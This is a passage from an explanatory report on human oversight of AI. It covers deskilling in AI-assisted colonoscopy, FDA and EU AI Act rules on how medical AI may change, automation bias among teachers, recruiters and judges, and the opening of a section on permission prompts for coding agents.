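The Polish study had no comparison clinic that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In one large change, Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

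These patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. For example, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases. Doctors may also have worked faster with longer lists, and a quick inspection misses more. The records did not include how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so the researchers couldn't check this.

Chance may have exaggerated the fall. At the clinic with the highest starting rate, detection dropped by about 12 points from 39.7 per cent. An unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three, with or without AI. But this regression to the mean can't easily explain why the rate also fell at the clinics that started low.

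It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. Doctors found the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods, at about six per 100 colonoscopies. So they seem to have missed mostly less advanced growths, although advanced ones were too rare for a precise comparison.

### Lost skill or lost attention

If AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less vigilant, including on days when the software was off, rather than less skilled. They had decades of experience and only three months of exposure to AI, and they still did nearly half of their procedures without it. Such a large effect from lack of practice would be surprising so soon.

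Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that support this explanation. In one, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance. In the other, mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. The distinction affects the remedy, because practice can restore a lost skill, but someone who has stopped searching carefully needs a reason to start again.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads people. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI, and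 scheduling regular work or simulation with it switched off.

Their interpretation is possible, but the study did not measure these other tasks. If doctors had been exposing more of the bowel while the AI scanned for polyps, one might expect them to find more adenomas with AI than before it arrived, but they didn't. The clinics already had days without AI, and detection fell on those days. Switching the software off may therefore not be enough unless doctors also find out what they missed.

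In the same set of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed out that the detection rate excludes sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that are harder to see and can also lead to cancer. The loss might be greater for these lesions. They were particularly worried about trainees, who could learn to wait for the software's marks before they had learned to search for themselves. Kyle Lam also raised concerns about the effect on less experienced doctors.

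Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori accepted most of this in their reply. They agreed that serrated lesions and trainees needed study, called their work "hypothesis-generating", and said further trials were needed to find out whether the effect was real. Omer Ahmad of University College London was less cautious in his commentary accompanying the original paper. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, he called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

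### The Norwegian follow-up

Mori also worked on a larger study that reached a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because this measure didn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

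| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Their detection rate was also higher afterwards than before, but this apparent gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest rates before AI did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any point. Pedersen and colleagues had expected doctors to learn from the software and keep finding more polyps without it, but they found no lasting improvement or loss.

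The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, and the researchers measured their work on the days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear after doctors give up the software. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a lost skill. It wouldn't reassure a hospital that intends to keep its AI, because the hospital needs to know how well its doctors will perform when the system fails.

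The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors did so few colonoscopies in the last phase that the study could have missed a modest lasting change in that group. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before it. A lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it. Some found its sounds disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If they didn't rely on the AI, removing it would have had little effect on their performance.

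Okumura and colleagues studied a situation closer to the Polish one. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, detection without AI did not decline over the three years after the software was introduced, and doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving. But ordinary learning over such a long period could have hidden a decline caused by AI. The randomised crossover trials that Budzyń and colleagues called for would address this, because doctors would switch between periods with and without AI in different orders.

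There is still very little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of only six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without, and concluded that training with it improved their results. A before-and-after study could not show whether doctors who have always worked with AI failed to acquire a skill, because they have no earlier performance without it to compare with.

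## Rules that fix in advance how a medical AI may change

The makers of a locked program such as Transpara can still replace it with a new version. This creates a problem for regulators as well as clinics, because a regulator authorises a device on evidence about one version, and that evidence becomes less relevant each time the software changes. The problem is worse with a system that keeps learning. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that such a system could drift away from the version reviewed by the FDA, the US regulator.

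The traditional solution is to keep the model locked and make the company apply again before any significant change. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices then on the US market were locked.

But a locked model can become less accurate when patients or equipment change. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, 2024) tested models that look for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. It used the same kind of score as Sheng and Lu used for warning signs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell by as much as 0.18 at new sites, and retraining on a site's own data raised it by up to 0.23. Regulators therefore have to weigh the risk that an update will make a model worse against the risk of leaving it unchanged.

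### From a discussion paper to a statute

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found that the median time to clearance this way was 151 days in 2024. A company that retrained its model every quarter would have a new version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

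In April 2019, the FDA proposed in a discussion paper that makers could describe future changes in their first application. If the agency accepted this predetermined change control plan along with the device, the maker could carry out the listed changes without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Paulsen (2024) explains in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* that the section covers all medical devices, including those that don't use AI.

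FDA then set out what a plan for an AI device should contain, first in a draft in April 2023 and then in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three-part plan. The statute is binding, but most of the guidance is advice on how to satisfy it.

### The three parts of a plan

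The first part lists the changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. They might include better accuracy from retraining on more data of the same kind, compatibility with more scanners, or better performance in a subgroup of the patients the device already covers.

The second part is the protocol, which covers four stages of an update:

1. **Data:** how the maker will collect new cases, establish the right answers, and keep the test cases away from the developers.
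2. **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a shift in the data.
3. **Testing:** which measures the new version must meet, with pass marks fixed in advance.
4. **Release:** how the maker will install the update, inform users and monitor the results.

If the new version fails its tests, the maker has to record the failure and hold the update back. It may test again if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. But repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If a version no better than the old one has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is about 40 per cent. The FDA therefore asks makers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

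The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect.

Small losses can add up over successive updates. Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of emergencies, and no update may lower this by more than two percentage points. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, five updates could bring detection down to 80 per cent without breaking the rule. If it also compares each version with the original, detection can't fall below 88 per cent. The FDA recommends both comparisons. Boeing limited each MCAS movement but had no comparable limit on the total.

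When a company uses an existing device as the comparison for its own 510(k) application, the statute requires it to use the version the FDA reviewed, without later changes made under the plan.

### Changes that need a new application

A plan has to keep the device within its intended use. It should usually also leave alone the device's indications, meaning the condition and the patients it is for, because the FDA thinks it would be hard to judge in advance whether the device would be safe and effective for new ones. The agency illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

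| Device | Change allowed by its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with detection within a set margin of the original | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use on phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a thermal camera, or directly by patients |
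| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of pneumothorax |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a subgroup of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different standard from the one in the plan |

In the ventilator example, the change was on the list, but the maker couldn't follow the agreed method. Releasing a significant change without following that method could make the device unlawful to sell, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

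The intensive care example shows how retraining can accidentally take a device past its limits. The maker wanted better detection of instability and found that the new model could also predict it. The plan contained no tests for predictions, so good results on detection did not show that doctors could rely on the predictions.

### An update to lung software

One example is Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring with no known cause). The FDA authorised it together with a plan for how it may change, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan.

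The retrained program had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly rules out). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, because a model can do well on patients whose data it was trained on. The maker also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. If the new version met these conditions, the maker could release it without a new application.

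Under the FDA's general rules, the plan would not cover a version of Fibresolve that also diagnosed lung cancer, however accurate it was. It also would not cover a retrained version if the maker had changed how it determined which patients really had fibrosis.

The subgroup test partly protects against updates that move errors to cases doctors have stopped checking, the danger in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. It works only if the maker's subgroups match the ones doctors have in mind. For example, a doctor may have learned to trust the program on clear scans of people who never smoked, while the maker tests by age and sex.

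### Automatic updates and local versions

A plan has to specify whether updates will be manual or automatic. With manual updates, someone at the company can refuse to release a version that passes its tests but looks odd. The tests fixed in the plan may be the only check on a new version if updates are automatic.

The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but treats them as more complex, and advises makers to discuss them with the agency early. According to Paulsen, the agency would probably look at how specifically the maker can describe the changes, what limits them, how the maker will monitor performance at different sites, and how the label will stay current as the device changes by itself.

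Makers also have to specify whether a change applies everywhere or only at certain sites. Wu's results support local versions, since the models recovered most when trained on data from the site where they would be used. But one hospital may have too few cases to test its version properly. If a local version finds 45 of 50 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 90 per cent with a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 such cases, the margin would be about two points.

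Local versions also make the device harder to learn. A radiologist who works at two hospitals could use two versions of the same product that make different mistakes. The FDA wants the label to describe site-specific changes, but this helps only if the radiologist checks which version is running.

### How often makers use plans and update devices

The fullest count of plans is *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. Its results appear in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. The researchers also checked how much of each plan was public:

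| Part of the plan | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---:|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

These figures show only whether a part appears, so a single vague sentence could count. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the documentation for 34 radiology devices on an eight-point scale. The scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. Makers can keep trade secrets out of public documents, so the full plans may contain these details, but a hospital can't check.

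Other counts of plans are hard to reconcile with Dabek's. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone, or one in six, while Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of that year. The official records may partly explain the differences, because the radiology researchers found discrepancies between the FDA's database and its summaries for 9 of their 34 devices. On any of these counts, most new devices have no plan, but plans may be becoming more common, as 22 of the 34 radiology devices were cleared in 2025.

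Retraining was also rare before the FDA finalised its guidance. Wu found that makers had reported updates with new data to the regulator for less than 2 per cent of authorised AI devices, but had reported new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. Makers may find a new function easier to sell than continued accuracy. The rate of retraining could be higher if some makers didn't report it.

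*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes obstacles to retraining besides cost and delay. Privacy law may have forced a company to delete some of the original data, and retraining a very large model may take too much computing power. Many products are also too new to have declined badly. According to the paper, no rule defines when an update is due or who should detect that a model has become unreliable. An FDA plan can fill that gap for one device by naming a trigger for updates, but few devices have a plan.

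For now, a clinician is more likely to work with an ageing model than with one that changes every month. Their knowledge of the model's weaknesses can still go out of date, for instance when the hospital buys a new scanner, and they will not get an update notice when that happens.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

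The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what such a description should contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. The Act's concept of "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also applies to medical AI. A company could therefore settle its planned changes under one law and still have to work out what the other requires. Carvalho makes a similar criticism, but notes that Article 96 requires the European Commission to develop guidelines on substantial modification.

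For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) as adopted requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop.

A feedback loop could form in breast screening. Suppose a program wrongly gives low scores to one kind of tumour. Women with these tumours get one reader instead of two, and the reader, reassured by the score, misses some of the cancers. The clinic records the women whose cancers were missed as healthy. If the program then learns from those records, it will score similar images even lower. Some of the missed cancers would be diagnosed before the next screening, but the clinic could correct those records only months later, and only if someone linked the diagnoses to the original images.

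Keeping a person involved doesn't prevent this feedback loop, because the person's errors supply the false data. Independent readers who haven't seen the program's score would give it better answers to learn from. The FDA has no equivalent article on feedback loops, but it asks makers how they establish the right answers and, when clinicians provide them, what information those clinicians had.

### What clinicians learn about an update

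Both sets of rules control what the maker may change. They affect a clinician's understanding of the change only indirectly, mainly through what the maker tells users. (Article 14 of the AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.)

The US FDA can require labelling that people need to use a changing device safely. It recommends that the label disclose the plan and, after an update, describe what changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. It also suggests that makers consider whether users can read the new label before installing an update or opt out of it, and whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version. The maker decides how to address these questions, so a hospital can't assume that it will have either option.

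In Dabek's study, 74 per cent of the 43 plans described how users would be notified. Of these, 70 per cent used labels or instructions, 33 per cent a notice in the software itself and 30 per cent direct correspondence, with many using more than one method. A label may never reach the person reading the scans, but only about a quarter of all 43 plans publicly described a notice on the screen where clinicians work.

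A clinician who reads the notice may still not know what to do differently. A rise in sensitivity from 88 to 91 per cent is good news, but it doesn't show which cases now need more care, and the maker may not know either. FDA asks whether tests on stored data are enough or whether users need to try the new version, so a maker who can justify using only stored data could release an update that no clinician had tested.

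One of the FDA's suggestions would help more. The agency asks makers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model and whether they plan to tell anyone about clinically important differences in the results. The doctor in Bansal's example could learn a good deal from a list of patients whose predictions had changed. If most of the new errors were among the elderly, she would know to start checking those patients again.

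## The legal duty of human oversight and the people who carry it out

Rules on planned changes mostly constrain the maker of a system, but the EU's AI Act also covers the person who oversees it. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or serves a purpose listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, education, asylum or credit scoring. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

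### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do what this table lists, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples are invented.

| The overseer must be able to | Example: software that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | The recruiter knows that it handles career breaks badly, and notices when it starts ranking everyone from one college last |
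| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | The recruiter knows that a high rank may make them read an application less critically |
| Interpret its output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 is not an 80 per cent chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter interviews someone it ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | The recruiter halts a batch of rejection emails |

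Under this duty, an overseer can monitor the system (on the loop) without approving each decision (in the loop). The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. The second check is less useful when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses half of the false matches, a quarter get past both when their errors are independent, but half do when they miss the same ones.

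Article 14 also covers limits on what a system can do, though less directly. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a system should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that it can't override. The provider chooses these constraints and the other oversight measures before the system goes on sale, and either builds them in or leaves them for the deployer to put in place.

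The deployer has its own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law therefore includes Sterz and colleagues' conditions of knowledge and power, at least formally, though an update can still leave the overseer's knowledge out of date.

### The start dates

None of this applies yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm page Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, there are now two dates:

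| Start date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | Systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for the stand-alone systems and 12 months for the products. The amendment also moved machinery from the full high-risk rules to the law for its own sector. The oversight duty itself did not change; the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the Act as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to it.

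### Naming automation bias in a law

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. It mentions only automation bias, and the legislative history doesn't explain why. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means trusting software less than a human even after seeing that the software is more accurate.

Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but this wording is weak, and a provider could try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should expect more, because the article as a whole requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour isn't effective. The earlier finding that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after a warning supports their concern.

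The duty also falls on the provider, which has less influence over automation bias than the deployer. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, the working environment and whether anyone has to answer for a decision, all of which affect the bias. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could read Articles 14 and 26 together and hold deployers responsible for the causes they control, but no court has tested this interpretation.

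Enforcement would be difficult even then. A recruiter who accepts a bad ranking may have trusted the software too much, or may have read the application carefully and agreed. You can't tell which from one decision, and an experiment to find out would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for instance, check time stamps to see whether the recruiter was approving a ranking every few seconds.

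A provider that fears a fine for automation bias could also overcorrect by designing its interface to cast doubt on every output. People would then override more correct answers, which, by the accuracy formula for AI advice, can easily reduce overall accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including other biases, so that the duty can change as the evidence does.

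They also note that the oversight duty in Article 14 doesn't apply if the provider itself judges that a system in one of the listed fields poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias can lead software to influence decisions even when its maker meant it only as support.

### Teachers who reviewed a wrong grade

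The duty assumes that a competent person with the power to overrule a system will do so when it is wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this assumption on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. In one version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

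The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI had suggested the grade. The teachers then gave their own, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

| Suggested grade | Average distance if a colleague gave it | Average distance if an AI gave it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.2 points, or about 14 per cent. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and regions, it was 0.3 points (margin of error from 0.1 to 0.5), or 22 per cent. When the grade was too lenient, whether teachers thought it came from an AI made no significant difference.

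The label mattered less than the teachers' general reluctance to change the grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair grade. On average, teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error and less than half of the lenient one, regardless of who they thought had made it. They had the equivalent of an answer key and no deadline. An overseer who must work out the right answer might do worse, although teachers might also take more care with a real pupil than with a survey exercise.

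The AI label made the most difference among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been chance. Some of the margins of error overlap, so Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing these groups. If the pattern is real, deployers may tend to choose overseers whom the label affects more. A school looking for someone with the "competence" to oversee its grading software would probably pick a well-qualified teacher who is confident with technology.

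Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, but this is less certain than the main result. The researchers asked about the grader's competence only after the teachers had graded, and teachers on average rated the supposed AI as less able than a colleague even when it was strict.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou argues that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just be told that AI can be wrong. Her team is developing training on this for teachers. Article 14's only explicit requirement on automation bias is awareness. Until someone tests the training, the experiment gives little reason to think that awareness alone would have changed many grades.

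### Recruiters and bankers who followed biased advice

A reviewer with the answers in front of them can see that a grade is wrong, but discrimination is harder to see because it usually shows only across many decisions. Researchers at the European Commission asked recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some had advice from an AI designed to reduce bias, some had advice from an AI without that design, and a comparison group had no advice. The study involved 1,400 professionals, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog.

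EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which professionals were just as likely to follow an unfair AI system as a fair one, so human review did not filter out the unfair advice. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not remove the biases they already had. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

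The professionals weren't necessarily careless. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the promise, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who reads the applications one by one may find nothing wrong with any of them. Even someone who calculates the ratio can't tell bias from chance with 20 applicants, and EU discrimination law doesn't treat such a ratio as decisive.

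A company could detect this kind of bias by counting results over hundreds of decisions. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. The EU Policy Lab likewise recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Neither approach depends on a recruiter spotting discrimination in a single application.

### Judges who saw a risk score

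The teachers and recruiters were taking part in studies, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined judges deciding real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation for all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in a random half.

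| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the tool somewhat more often when they could see its recommendation. They didn't demand cash bail more often overall, so the tool seems to have changed which defendants had to pay it rather than how many.

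The researchers could not directly measure whether the decisions improved, because when a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. But the two groups were formed at random, so about the same share of people in each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and the researchers could count how many of those people received one. If that number is higher in one group, the number who faced cash bail unnecessarily must be lower there by the same amount.

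On this measure, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy. Following the tool every time would have been worse. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail far more often than the judges' decisions did. These are interim results from one county, and they measure only how well judges predicted misconduct. Judges also have to consider other things, such as the harm of jailing someone who can't pay.

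The trial showed some benefit from human oversight. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation still rejected it in almost half of the cases where it was for cash bail, which spared many people a deposit. But judges who never saw the recommendation were just as accurate, so oversight mostly protected people from a risk that the tool itself had introduced. *Man and machine* (2026), a review from the University of Leuven, similarly concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

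### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various governments. Some restricted decisions made by machines alone, some stressed that officials did not have to follow a machine's advice, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

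He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, so the policies don't protect the public. He also argues that promising human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility when the algorithm does harm. The blame then falls on the overseer, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

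Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The later experiments with teachers and recruiters support the claim that overseers often fail, but none of the three studies tests whether an oversight rule has led anyone to adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected. Some cases look like this, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments. EDPS reports that its makers had counted on oncologists to catch such errors. Many of those doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

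The Dane County trial is the kind of evidence Green wants, and it would have made the tool hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. But producing that evidence took a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 arrests. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that testing each oversight arrangement might be the best standard, but doubt that legislators would impose the expense on every high-risk system. For a system that changes in use, Green's proposal would also need a rule for when an agency has to test again.

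### Giving overseers better conditions

Another response is to keep the overseers and improve their working conditions. The EDPS agrees with much of the criticism. It rejects the assumption that a person can make up for a defective system, and treats oversight as one safeguard among several. Its recommendations include giving overseers enough time for each review, training, clear rules on when to intervene, and assurance that they won't be penalised for overriding the system.

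EDPS describes cases where these were missing. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands to repay benefits. Management set targets for the number of demands, and many went out without a proper check.

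Removing such obstacles is necessary but may not be enough. The Greek teachers had no manager to fear or targets to meet, and they still left much of the error uncorrected.

Better explanations don't reliably solve the problem either, because they can make a bad recommendation more convincing. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients with help from software. The clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate when the software was wrong and gave a simple explanation.

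Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, looked at how far a better interface can help. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week, the tutors had to review at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt disconnected from the students and from one another, and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference.

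In the last weeks of the study, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating. They also added a sharing feature, which gave the tutors a sense of community. But the tutors still didn't know whether their comments mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can solve this if overseers never see what their interventions do.

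This was partly because the tutors' feedback went into the system only once, as the lecturer sensibly wanted to check its quality before it changed how the assistant treated students. Limiting adaptation in this way protected the students, but it left the tutors with no sign that they were having an effect. A course could ease the conflict by using a test version of the assistant to show tutors how their comments would change it. The study is small and didn't count the errors that tutors caught, so it can't show that more satisfying oversight is also more accurate.

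The EDPS also recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's advice, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding by itself and apply safeguards to match. This answers Green more directly, because deployers could no longer use the presence of a reviewer as an excuse for a weaker system. They would still have to find out how heavily their staff rely on the advice, for instance by planting known errors.

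### The person the decision is about

Article 14 is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, but the article itself gives the person affected no part in the oversight. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research also tends to leave this person out. Researchers study whether a judge, a doctor or a recruiter exercises good judgement with AI, but seldom whether the person being judged can understand the decision, question it and help to reshape it. Ji presents an argument rather than data, but it is relevant to the experiments. The pupil with the harsh grade still lost about a point and a half on average, even though the reviewer was free to correct it.

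A reviewer who sees only the file and the score may also lack the facts that matter most. Some of the Greek teachers wrote that an AI couldn't know that a pupil had been ill, or had missed lessons because their teacher was away. A human reviewer wouldn't know either unless someone told them. A right to appeal, unlike an internal check, gives the pupil a chance to tell them.

European data protection law gives people some protection against human review that has no real effect on a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's decision depends decisively on it, even though someone at the bank formally makes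 that decision. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a company could fully meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

Review can also come too late. The EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for the police to arrest and search. An officer may review the case and release someone the system wrongly identified, but only after the police have arrested and searched them.

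## Coding agents and permission prompts

Coding agents, which are language models with tools for working on software, use permission prompts to ask a developer for approval before changing a file or running a command. Each prompt lets the developer block that action before it does any harm. But an agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon, and a developer who has stopped reading the prompts has very little control over what the agent does.

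The problem now affects a large share of developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which agent use rose from 31 per cent of developers in 2025 to 59 per cent in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller.

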